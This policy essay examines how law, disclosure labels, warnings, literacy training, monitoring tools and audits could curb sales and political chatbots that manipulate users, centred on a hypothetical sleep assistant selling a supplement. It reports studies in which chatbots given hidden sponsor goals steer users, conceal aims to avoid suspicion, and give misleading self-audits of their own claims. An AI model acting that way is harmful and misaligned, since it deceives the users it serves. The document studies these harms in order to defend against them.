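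In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for AI services that simulate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation that damages users' mental health, and the use of algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to steer users into unreasonable decisions. Providers could not make psychological control or addiction a design goal. They had to make it easy to leave and prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The pressure that some companion apps put on users who tried to leave would have been hard to reconcile with these rules.

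The draft's clause on unreasonable decisions did not require proof of significant harm, so as written it covered more than the AI Act. It also left officials to decide what is unreasonable. The draft banned content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, but it did not restrict persuasion by the state. A sleep assistant would fall under such rules only if it behaved like a human companion.

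### The sleep case, step by step

| What the operator does | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Does not tell her that the assistant is AI | Must be disclosed, probably with reminders | No general federal duty; some state laws require it |
| Hides the contract | Banned as an unfair commercial practice | Probably banned as deceptive |
| Uses her remarks about sleep to choose the pitch | Needs explicit consent | Largely untouched by federal law; banned for mental health chatbots in Utah |
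| Makes the false pitch | Banned | Banned |
| Makes the timed pitch | Probably banned as aggressive; banned by the AI Act only if significant harm is likely | Unclear; depends on the test for unfairness |
| Records which approaches work on her | Allowed with consent, and she can object | Largely untouched; Californians can ask to see stored inferences |
| Makes the accurate pitch and discloses the contract | Untouched, if she has agreed to the use of her data | Untouched |

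The worst versions of the sleep case are already illegal in both places, mostly under laws written long before chatbots could sell anything.

### Where the rules run out

The first gap is the harm threshold in the AI Act. A system that does a little harm to each of many people may never meet it. Consumer law fills most of this gap for purchases, but not for opinions. A one-point shift in support for a policy doesn't significantly harm any individual voter, even though it could decide a referendum.

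Privacy law has a different weakness, Kopp points out, because the rights to see and delete personal information apply to stored records. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that inferences a company draws about a consumer can be personal information, which the consumer has a right to see. But an assistant can infer that the woman is frightened, choose its next sentence accordingly and discard the inference, leaving her nothing to inspect or delete. California's rights over automated decisions don't help either, because they cover only "significant" decisions, and the regulations expressly exclude advertising from these. Kopp sees the same weakness in a bill before Congress that would restrict targeted ads to minors but exempt marketing that responds to a user's latest prompt.

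Kopp's criticism applies less to the GDPR, which covers any processing of data about an identifiable person, however brief. The woman therefore has rights in Europe, but she would struggle to use them because a request for her data cannot return an inference that the system has already deleted.

Advertising rules depend on someone being able to identify the advertisement. A label can mark the sentence that recommends the supplement, but it can't easily mark a lukewarm description of the free sleep course, or the kind of caveats about rival products that stood out in the e-book experiment. The problem is greater if the assistant names no brand and only presents supplements as the natural remedy, or if the operator owns the product and nobody pays for placement. Consumer law can in principle treat the whole answer as misleading, but a regulator would have to show that the sales instruction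 made the assistant slightly less positive about the alternatives.

This is hard to prove because every customer gets a different conversation, and one transcript shows little when the model might have written the same thing without the instruction. A regulator could demand the system prompt and the logs, or create test accounts and compare the answers given with and without the instruction. It would probably need hundreds of conversations to detect a modest bias, but standard statistical methods would work. Detecting a chatbot that misbehaves only with a susceptible 2 percent of users would be much harder, since random test accounts would mostly resemble the other 98 percent.

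### Is enforcement enough?

Industry groups argue that the EU needs no new rules. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), written for the Computer and Communications Industry Association, objects that the proposal duplicates existing law despite the Commission's promise to cut red tape. The Commission's own 2024 review partly supports this view. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the review found that the main consumer directives were still fit for purpose in principle but were becoming less effective against manipulative design and personalisation. The real reason for turning the directive into a regulation, according to the blog, is better enforcement.

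Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* but argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users. The article cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including lost time. That figure covers all the practices in the proposal, from subscriptions to influencer marketing, so it is of little use for estimating harm from chatbots.

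Enforcement so far has dealt with neighbouring problems:

- **Data protection:** in 2025, Italy's privacy regulator fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million, mainly for lacking a valid legal basis to process users' data and for failing to check ages.
- **Consumer information:** the same year, Italy's competition authority opened a case against DeepSeek over inadequate warnings that its chatbot can make things up.
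- **Manipulative design:** Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.
- **Companion chatbots:** in September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test their companions and make money from users' engagement. This was a study and accused nobody of breaking the law.

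None of these cases concerned a chatbot that adapted a sales pitch to one person, so the theory that existing law can handle that is untested. The Amazon settlement shows that general rules on unfair selling can produce large penalties without a special law for each new technique, but that case also relied on a statute about online subscriptions. A 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the FTC to recover consumers' money under its general powers alone, and the agency usually cannot use those powers to fine a company for a first offence. An operator that hid a sponsor might therefore face little more than an order to stop.

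The argument that existing law is enough is strongest for secret sponsorship and false statements, where regulators mainly lack evidence and resources. It is weak for political persuasion by an operator that nobody has paid. No rule prohibits an accurate, tailored pitch from a disclosed sponsor, so better enforcement would not affect it. Whether that is a gap depends on whether such a pitch wrongs the woman, and philosophical accounts of manipulation differ on that.

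## Do labels, warnings and training protect people?

Strict rules on persuasive chatbots are harder to justify if a line of text on the screen protects people just as well. Researchers have tested several such measures, and the results depend heavily on what the text discloses. In the sleep case, the operator could tell the woman four different things:

- **This is an AI:** she is talking to a machine.
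- **This is an ad:** the supplement is a sponsored product.
- **This system has a goal:** the operator has instructed the assistant to persuade her to buy it.
- **This reply was adapted to you:** the assistant chose its words because of what she said about her mother.

### Telling people that it is an AI

EU law has required chatbots to carry an AI notice since August 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a notice in the week before the requirement took effect. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was given the fact-based instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat.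 The experiment was large enough to rule out the label having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98 to 99 percent said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5 percent of those shown no label remembered seeing one.

Labeling a written message as AI-generated doesn't seem to make it much less persuasive, even when readers believe the label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6 percent of participants believed a label naming an AI or a human as the author of a policy message. The labels had no significant effect on how much people's views changed, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

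Earlier studies disagreed about the effect of AI labels, partly because some measured what people thought of the source rather than how much it influenced them. In one experiment summarised in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people rated an adviser as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice.

The evidence is mixed on whether labels matter in conversations that correct false beliefs. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that each of them held. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert. Belief fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant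 difference between the two groups. Among those told it was an expert, 45 percent clearly believed the chatbot was human and 21 percent suspected it was an AI.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that, when the subject was COVID-19, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who believed they were talking to a human. The second group also considered their partner more neutral. However, the researchers excluded 87 people from that group, about a third of it, because they doubted that their partner was human. If doubters are harder to persuade in general, removing them from only one group would exaggerate the difference. Boissin and colleagues kept such people in their main analysis.

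### Telling people that it is an ad

In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, one group received a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of those products. In this group, 55.5 percent chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 percent of those who talked to a persuading chatbot with no warning or labels. The difference was not statistically significant, and the standard errors imply a plausible range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The instruction to persuade had added 34 points, so even a 12-point fall would leave most of its effect in place.

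People who saw the labels were also poor at identifying the books the chatbot favoured, with an average accuracy of 35.1 percent. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have connected a product's sponsorship with bias in the chatbot. A person with no strong preference may also see little reason to avoid a sponsored book.

After the experiment, the researchers revealed which products were sponsored and let people reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, and it fell just as much among people who had seen the labels during the experiment.

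### Telling people that the system has a goal

A third group in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr saw the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its aim. Support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points in this group, half as much as in the others. People in this group also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. They wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no disclosure. However, the experiment required at least two rounds of conversation, whereas in real life they could have ignored the chatbot altogether.

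Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that any website or school could give. The warning explains in a few sentences that language models can sound confident without being balanced, may present one side of an issue, and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate." In two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans, participants read either the warning or nothing, then talked to a chatbot that usually argued against their view. The first experiment covered housing policy and used GPT-4.1, and the second covered 15 political questions and used Grok 4.5.

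Warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1 percent when averaged as percentages across issues, with a plausible range of 36.8 to 59.5. The average reduction in points was 2.06 on a 100-point scale, which would be only about a quarter of the 8.42-point average change without a warning. Warnings helped under both methods of averaging, but the size of the benefit depends on the method because the shifts varied so much between issues.

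In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This reduced the shift by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning. A general warning may therefore provide much of the protection of a specific one, which is useful if an operator won't reveal its instructions.

Not every general warning works. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), GPT-4.1 talked to 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, one group read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts and are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth" on contested matters. This warning had no detectable effect on how persuasive the conversation was.

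Two other groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. One of these groups also received facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive to that party.

| What people read first | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in the chatbot's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| Training data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
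| The same, plus the chief executive's political links | 0.86 | 28% |

The warnings that worked in these experiments gave people a reason to think the chatbot was working against them or for somebody else, while the even-handed notice described the chatbot only as an imperfect tool. The two kinds of warning were tested in different studies, though, and the even-handed notice was tested on factual misconceptions rather than political attitudes.

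### Telling people that a message was adapted to them

In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 666, 432 and 669 people. Participants read real political ads from Facebook, some of which matched their openness to experience. A pop-up on half of the matching ads warned participants that the style appeared tailored to appeal to them. On a five-point scale, the pop-up lowered ratings of persuasiveness by 0.03 to 0.06 points, which the researchers consider practically zero. Matching ads kept most of their advantage of 0.15 to 0.22 points over other ads.

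Some participants may have taken the warning as a recommendation, since it told them that the ad suited them. The researchers had also told them that the personality data came from surveys they had filled in themselves, which probably made the tailoring seem less intrusive. The study used fixed ads, and participants rated how persuasive the ads were rather than reporting a change of opinion.

There is less evidence on chatbots. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people clearly noticed when an AI used their personal context, yet their rankings still moved towards its advice. The paper recommends telling users what outcome the system is advocating, whose objective it serves and how their information changed its argument. When Wei and colleagues told people about the heart-rate sensing, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions showed no matching change.

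The woman with the sleep trouble would probably see the label "personalised for you" as describing a feature. A more useful notice would tell her that the assistant was trying to sell her a supplement and had mentioned dependence because of her mother.

### Learning how a model works

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 274 Americans either watched a video on the history of AI or spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. The players predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and picked the answer that a scoring system would prefer. In these tasks they produced persuasive messages about losing weight and saw how a model can use emotion and personal details.

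Everyone then talked with one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money without naming a cause, and one helped with a hotel booking while featuring certain hotels. The players had 42 percent lower odds than the video group of paying or choosing a featured hotel. If half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37 percent of the players would have been. The result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045), the plausible range runs from 4 to 65 percent lower odds, and nobody spent real money.

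The game raised people's scores on a questionnaire about AI literacy, but those scores did not predict who resisted persuasion. The game's lessons on persuasion may have mattered more than its explanation of how AI is trained, or the questionnaire may not have measured what people learned.

Nobody knows how long any of this protection lasts. The experiments on warnings and the game all measured people's responses in the same session. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that people may get used to a disclosure they see repeatedly, and an assistant's users could see one every day.

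### Why a warning can help, and when it may not

The usual explanation is that people who recognise an attempt to persuade them start to argue back. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out this idea, the persuasion knowledge model, in 1994. The newer experiments fit it fairly well. People who had read the chatbot's instructions reported more counter-arguing, and those warned of a hostile political bias wrote longer and more argumentative messages. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counter-arguing only after measuring attitudes, so they cannot show that counter-arguing caused the resistance.

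Tactics are harder to recognise if each person faces a different one. A course can teach people to spot false urgency or flattery, but the assistant in the sleep case uses neither when it brings up the woman's mother. Other users never receive that pitch, so nobody can warn her about it in advance. Operators can also make their aims hard to see. Velez and colleagues, for example, told their assistant to argue only where this would not arouse suspicion. A general warning about motives avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on recognising any particular tactic.

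Accurate arguments can also persuade people, and they contain no trick to spot. *Just the Facts* (2026) links the success of conspiracy dialogues to relevant counter-evidence rather than to rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. Someone who argues back in such a conversation may only be resisting good evidence. If a sponsor has selected the facts, each one will still turn out to be accurate when checked. The woman would need to know about the free sleep course that the assistant left out, and a warning doesn't mention it.

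### Do warnings make people distrust good information?

Warnings can also protect false beliefs, as a study by DiGiuseppe and Robison shows. Its chatbot was instructed to be truthful and to argue for the consensus among academic economists, so the political warnings made people less likely to give up their misconceptions. Among people who had strongly held a misconception, 34.4 percent abandoned it without a warning and 22.1 percent did after the strongest warning. That warning also slightly lowered general trust in chatbots. Most of the chatbot's corrective effect remained, but a politician could use the same method to weaken the effect of accurate information.

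Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI after their warning. The estimate was a fall of 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, with a range from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69. This is encouraging, but people could still trust AI in general while discounting a particular accurate answer. The researchers didn't test the warning with a chatbot that was giving balanced information.

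The role-playing game came closer to such a test because it included both a charity appeal and a request resembling a scam. The players were less likely to pay in either case. Those who did pay gave more to the charity and less to the scam than payers in the video group. This may be a sign of better judgement, but the study had about 45 people in each combination of training and chatbot, which is too few to tell.

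Whether a warning helps depends as much on how often chatbots mislead people as on how well the warning works. Suppose a person has ten conversations that would each move her views by 10 points, nine of them towards the better-supported answer and one away from it. A warning that halves every shift prevents 5 points of harm and 45 points of improvement. Showing the warning only when the chatbot is pursuing a sponsor's goal would avoid most of that loss, but the operator would have to disclose that goal honestly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

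### Assistants that watch the conversation

A separate program could warn the user without relying on the operator's honesty. Researchers have tested at least two in experiments, with promising results.

For *AI Watchdog* (2026), Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues built a browser tool in which a cartoon dog alerts people when a chatbot flatters them, favours a brand or uses one of three other manipulative patterns. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used these patterns. Without the tool, people followed 71.7 percent of the manipulative recommendations. When the tool alerted them as soon as it detected a pattern, they followed 53.7 percent. Making people write a response to each alert seemed to weaken the benefit. They followed 63.0 percent, which was not significantly different from either of the other two rates. Teaching people about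 the patterns beforehand did not significantly help.

The alerts worked without making people better at spotting manipulation themselves. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80 percent never flagged a manipulative one. This casts some doubt on the idea that people have to recognise a tactic to resist it. Alerts may work only by making people pause, but the experiment had about 30 people in each group, too few to establish that.

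In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that labels manipulative messages, highlights the wording involved, explains how the tactic may work on the user and reveals the chatbot's hidden incentives. In early interviews with 12 people, users found the labels helpful but mostly ignored a detailed side panel, so the researchers removed it. In the main experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those with the interface moved 78 percent less towards that objective than those without it.

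Revealing the goal may account for the larger effect, as it did in the policy experiment, but the two tools were tested with different chatbots and different outcome measures. Every chatbot in the second experiment was manipulative, so the result doesn't show what happens when the interface flags honest advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite earlier work in which monitors' mistakes steered people away from accurate content.

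A monitor for a commercial assistant would have to infer a goal that the operator has strong reasons to hide. It would also read everything the woman writes about her health. Anyone can download the model behind AI Watchdog, and its developers hope it could eventually run on the user's own device. Even then, a browser tool would not help her when she uses an app on her phone.

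## Should the rules be graded by risk or strict?

Warnings and monitoring tools don't stop the sleep assistant from selling. Lawmakers who want to limit the assistant itself can choose between two kinds of rule. A strict rule forbids a practice, perhaps with a few exceptions. A graded rule allows the practice but adds duties as the risk to the person rises.

### What the strict proposals would stop

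In 2023, Rosenberg proposed banning platforms from "closing the loop" around people for persuasive purposes, which means sensing a person's reaction and adjusting to it. The assistant could still pitch the supplement, but it could not use the woman's reaction to improve the pitch.

How much this forbids depends on which reactions count. The 2023 paper gives the example of tracking emotional reactions through the voice, face or other biometric signals. An assistant that only reads typed messages would comply with a ban on such tracking, and could still base its pitch on what the woman writes about her mother. In an article for CEPA, Rosenberg also proposes stopping systems from using verbal reactions. Taken literally, that would prevent a sales chatbot from answering an objection.

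Rosenberg set out exceptions in the January 2026 statement published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center. An agent could use a closed loop only to help people with something they had explicitly requested, and only in medicine, health or education, case by case and with their opt-in. Agents would also have to disclose when they speak for a sponsor, although Rosenberg would prefer to outlaw conversational advertising entirely.

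Without that last measure, much effective steering would go unregulated. For example, adding caveats about rival products stood out as a tactic in the e-book experiment, and an assistant could do this in the same way for every customer without sensing anything. An operator could also compare sales pitches across thousands of users and rewrite the system prompt overnight, which a ban on real-time feedback might not cover.

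In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (Noema magazine, November 2025), the law professor Martin Skladany proposes "datarails", a legal list of material that developers may not use for training. The list would include neuroscience and behavioural economics, such as research on loss aversion (people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains), herd behaviour and decisions under time pressure. Before any conversation starts, this would remove knowledge that a system could use to choose its first approach and adjust it.

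Skladany argues that limits on a chatbot's output fail because users keep finding ways around them, whereas developers can inspect a data set before training. Under this proposal, developers would have to document what they removed and hand over random samples. Governments, and hackers working for bounties, would try to get the finished model to reveal forbidden knowledge.

However, a system may not need this research to exploit people. Salespeople used false urgency long before anyone studied it, and novels, forums and sales manuals describe how they did it. Skladany accepts that AI might discover human weaknesses from ordinary communication, but considers this a poor reason to do nothing. The proposal may also target the wrong material. Nobody proposes deleting facts, yet using them changed opinions more than any other strategy in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

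Datarails would also have a drawback, because a model that had never read about false urgency would probably be worse at warning people about it. Skladany would allow exceptions for medical and public health research, and for educational tools kept separate from other AI systems, but does not list consumer protection.

Tarsney wants stricter standards for AI than for people, but does not propose banning potentially misleading AI from marketing or politics. Tarsney cites the scale and skill of AI persuasion, as well as three reasons from Owain Evans and colleagues: compared with people, AI systems could plausibly meet a higher standard more consistently, their freedom to lie matters less, and checking them could cost much less.

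Tarsney's remedies give people more information. Under "extreme transparency", AI-generated content would carry a record of the exact model version, the prompt, and the full unedited output. Separate "defensive systems" would check statements and add missing context. In the sleep case, such a system might add that a free course of exercises helps most people more than the supplement does.

These measures leave the whole loop running but make it easier to see. Disclosing the prompt would reveal the order to sell the supplement, and a similar disclosure halved the persuasive effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. But a company could train a model on sales results until it promoted the product without being told to, and the prompt would then reveal nothing. A defensive system could still detect that the assistant had left out the free course. Tarsney would want very strong assurances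 of political neutrality before any law made such systems compulsory.

### How graded rules would work

Supporters of graded rules can start from the fact that the same technique may help one person and exploit another. A coach that learns what keeps someone away from cigarettes uses much the same method as an assistant that learns what makes someone buy. Five features could separate them:

- **Sponsor's interest:** somebody other than the user gains if the persuasion works.
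- **Concealment:** the user cannot tell who that is or what the system is trying to achieve.
- **Learning from reactions:** the system records which approaches work on this person and reuses them.
- **Sensitive signals:** it uses health, emotions, political opinions or signals from the body.
- **Vulnerability:** the user is a child, or is in distress.

The following table is an illustration, not a summary of any existing law. The last column applies Rosenberg's 2026 wording.

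| Case | Features that matter | Duties under graded rules | Under a strict ban on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A health coach the user chose | Learning and health data, but the goal is the user's own | Consent to use health data; no outside sponsor; an easy way to stop | Allowed as an opt-in exception |
| A labelled product suggestion | An open sponsor | A clear label and the sponsor's name | Allowed if it does not adapt, unless lawmakers also outlaw conversational advertising |
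| A sponsored assistant that learns which appeals work | A sponsor and learning | Disclosure of the sales goal; separate consent to learning; no health or emotional data; records open to audit | Forbidden |
| The same assistant aimed at a child or someone in distress | A sponsor, learning and vulnerability | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A campaign bot | A sponsor, political opinions and often learning | The campaign's name and aim; published instructions; no inferred political profile | Forbidden if it adapts to the voter |

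A graded scheme should forbid concealment outright, which is why none of these cases include it. No legitimate service depends on hiding its sponsor, and EU consumer law already forbids businesses from doing so. The graded and strict approaches therefore overlap, since a sensible graded scheme includes some strict rules and Rosenberg's strict ban allows exceptions.

Those exceptions cover only health and education. A person could opt in to a chatbot that helps them quit smoking, but not to one that coaches them on saving money, even if they asked for it.

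Proposals for chatbot laws disagree about whether to allow targeted ads that are labelled. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, recommends requiring disclosure of paid content but opposes banning targeted advertising, even in a paper about children. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law by the consumer and privacy advocates Winters, Williams and Bouffard, would stop companies from using a chat log to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it. For example, a user's question about mattresses could not prompt the chatbot to show a mattress ad. The bill would also ban sponsored agents that fit their pitch to what a customer tells them, even if they were clearly labelled.

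Both approaches forbid the fourth case, but a rule that protects only vulnerable people requires the operator to recognise them. Kopp criticises American bills on children and chatbots because their protections apply only if a company knows the user is a minor. Recognising distress is a further problem because the assistant has to make the kind of emotional inference that the rule is meant to restrict.

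Winters and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by protecting everyone. Their bill would forbid "emotional profiling" beyond what a user's express request requires, with an exception for safety. The definition includes any processing that infers a person's emotions or vulnerabilities, even if the company never stores the result, so it would cover the momentary inferences that Kopp says privacy law tends to miss.

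Lawmakers can also let a system adapt but limit how long it learns. According to Kopp, a bill by Senator Edward Markey would ban advertising to minors and allow chatbots to personalise replies to them using only recently collected data. A chatbot could respond to what a teenager had just written but could not draw on months of observations. Washington State's law instead lists techniques that chatbots may not use, such as excessive praise to foster a minor's attachment or simulated distress when a minor wants to leave.

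The model bill's advertising rules cover goods, services and brands, so they would not apply to the campaign bot. The rest of the bill applies to all chatbots. The campaign would still have to follow its limits on emotional profiling and on using outside personal data, and the bot would have to tell voters that it was not human. Rosenberg's ban would go further, because it covers any attempt to talk people into a belief by adapting to their reactions. A bot that gave every voter the same answers could still operate under either proposal if it made the required disclosures.

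### Objections to regulation

Ordinary help is often persuasive, and any rule on persuasion has to account for that. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) examines simulated everyday conversations for unrequested persuasion. Even an assistant with no sponsor would be trying to persuade the woman if it explained why sleep exercises are worth the effort. Neither graded nor strict rules would work if regulators had to decide whether each such sentence was help or persuasion.

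Regulators can often avoid judging whether a conversation is manipulative by asking whose goal the system pursues and what its operator rewards. They can find this in a contract, a system prompt or a training score, without interpreting the conversation. They can also ban particular methods. El-Sayed and colleagues consider deception inherently harmful to the process of persuasion because it always bypasses a person's rational decision-making, so a ban on false claims does not need a general definition of manipulation. Neither approach fully covers a chatbot that learns from users' approval ratings how to exploit them. Nobody gave it a persuasive goal, so a ban on feedback loops with a persuasive purpose might miss it, and a regulator would need a rule about effects.

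The evidence supports rules on secret sales goals more than rules on personalisation. Instructing the AI to sell had a large effect on which e-books people chose. Tailoring added little to political conversations, and eight weeks of hidden arguments barely moved opinions, so a sceptic can also object that these effects are too small to justify new restrictions.

There is hardly any evidence in either direction about systems that learn from one person's reactions over time, and Kopp notes that no study has tested the persuasive effects of language models on minors. A ban now would disrupt little business that we know of, since no public evidence shows a deployed assistant that learns which tactics work on each user. Waiting could make regulation harder. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that privacy laws for social media came long after companies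 had established their business models. But the lack of evidence also counts against a ban, which would prevent uses whose benefits nobody has measured yet.

Some critics object on free speech grounds. Huddleston, in *No, We Shouldn't Ban AI Chatbots*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that banning chatbots would harm speech and innovation. This argument is weaker against a ban on one sales method, because the chatbot and its information would still be available. Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, focuses on the listener's freedom of thought and quotes a US Supreme Court justice who called it "absolute". Lawmakers could cite that freedom as a weighty interest, but the speaker would still have constitutional protection.

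Supporters of regulation worry about the courts too. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) told Maryland's senators that it supported the aims of a chatbot bill, but that the bill as drafted would be ineffective and expose the state to lawsuits. Winters and colleagues, one of whom works at EPIC, say they wrote their model bill to survive such challenges. Their bill mostly restricts what companies do with data, not what chatbots say. But it singles out advertising, much as Vermont's failed law on prescription data singled out marketing.

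Another objection is that strict rules would sacrifice useful persuasion. *Language models are persuasive* (Stafford, 2025) argues that the models' persuasiveness is a good thing. The conspiracy experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand partly supports this, although the participants had not asked the chatbot to change their minds. Rosenberg's wording would allow a company to offer such a conversation only if the user requested it and it qualified as education or health. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) also expect AI tutors to adapt to a learner's needs and sustain the learner's motivation.

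Opt-in exceptions would preserve much of this, but somebody has to decide which subjects qualify, and useful services will fall outside any short list. A graded scheme can allow all persuasion towards a goal the user chose, but that makes it easier for companies to get around the rules by describing their own goals as the user's. The supplement maker, for example, could call its assistant a sleep coach.

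Openly available models are a problem for both approaches. Tarsney says that if only a few companies hold the most capable models, they can require customers to disclose their prompts, check the disclosures against their own records and cut off repeat offenders. Once anyone can download such models, even basic transparency rules become much harder to enforce. Skladany's datarails would be particularly easy to undo, since a user could train a downloaded model further on the forbidden books. The persuasion model that Liu and colleagues trained was small enough that such training would take fairly little computing power.

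The law can still bind whoever uses the model. A regulator can act against a supplement maker, wherever its model came from, because the company has a name, a bank account and a product to deliver. But a foreign government running disguised campaign accounts may have nothing a regulator can reach, and it would ignore a strict ban as readily as a graded duty.

### How an auditor could find a breach

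Researchers can learn a good deal by sending many models the same request. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Wu and colleagues nudged 23 models to favour sponsored flights, and most of them recommended one that cost about twice as much. The follow-up study tested twelve models and found that users can often avoid sponsored recommendations by adding a request of their own. The most effective of the four requests tested cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero across two from OpenAI. The researchers supplied the sponsor's instruction themselves, so these results show how models behave when an operator gives such an instruction, not how often operators give one.

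Auditing with identical requests works well if the assistant steers everyone the same way. Suppose instead that it recommends the supplement in 10 percent of conversations with most users, but in 30 percent with the 2 percent who seem anxious. An auditor who sends the same request from blank accounts will find a rate of 10 percent, however often they repeat it. Accounts that resembled the whole population would average 10.4 percent. By the standards used earlier for planning a test, distinguishing that from 10 percent would take about 90,000 conversations on each side of the comparison.

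Synthetic profiles make the search much easier. If the auditor creates accounts that differ only in whether the user seems anxious, about 60 conversations of each kind are enough to distinguish a 30 percent rate from a 10 percent rate. The auditor has to guess the right trait, but could test 20 candidates with roughly 4,500 conversations in total, even after allowing for the greater risk of a false alarm. The audit could still miss a combination of traits or a sign that nobody thought to include.

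*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a way to run such accounts. The researchers define each persona from survey data, and an AI agent operates the account following a fixed pattern of behaviour. They can change a persona's attributes while keeping its behaviour the same, or change its behaviour while keeping its attributes the same. Comparing versions of the same persona should cancel out many of the agent's biases.

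An auditor could adapt this method to look for persuasion profiles. The auditor would create two sets of accounts with the same age, job and sleep problem. One set would respond well to reassurance and ignore discounts, and the other would do the opposite. If the assistant increasingly reassured the first set and offered discounts to the second, it would be learning from their reactions. The test would take weeks, and an operator might recognise the artificial accounts and treat them differently.

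Retained records are harder to evade and cover real users' conversations. A regulator could use them to rerun a conversation with and without the sponsor's instruction and compare the answers. This would require the transcript, the system prompt, the version of the model and whatever the assistant had in memory. The regulator would also need the training rewards to find goals that the prompt does not mention.

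Asking the model why it wrote something is a poor substitute. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave models three facts about a user and had them write a personalised response. Each model then classified its own claims about the user as grounded in the facts, reasonably inferred, stereotyped or fabricated. The paper concludes that such self-audits are misleading.

Keeping records creates a privacy risk, because a log of the sleep conversation contains health information about two people. Winters and colleagues would generally limit storage to five years and let users download their own logs. A federal version of the bill from the Consumer Federation of America (2026) would require the government to get a wiretap warrant before compelling a company to hand over chats. That protects users from surveillance, but it could also slow an audit unless the law gives inspectors another way to get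 the chats. Keeping the operator's instructions for years and the chats for a much shorter time would reduce this conflict between privacy and auditing, because the instructions don't contain what users confide.

Independent researchers could examine more systems than a regulator has staff for, but they need a legal right of access. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, describes how social media companies withdrew access they had granted voluntarily. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying political ads. Twitter ended free academic access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. The EU's Digital Services Act now gives researchers access to platform data for studying systemic risks, though it is unclear how far the act covers private conversations with an assistant.

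Without such a right, researchers mostly depend on users donating their chats, which Belli considers slow and difficult. Belli prefers the approach of European food law, in which legislation defines what is safe and authorities take their own samples. Under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, by contrast, companies largely choose their own tests.

### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and trustees owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which means they may not use their position to serve someone else at the client's expense. Under a similar duty for assistants, an auditor would only have to show that the operator put a sponsor's interests ahead of the woman's, whether or not the assistant used a profile, learned from her reactions or deceived her.

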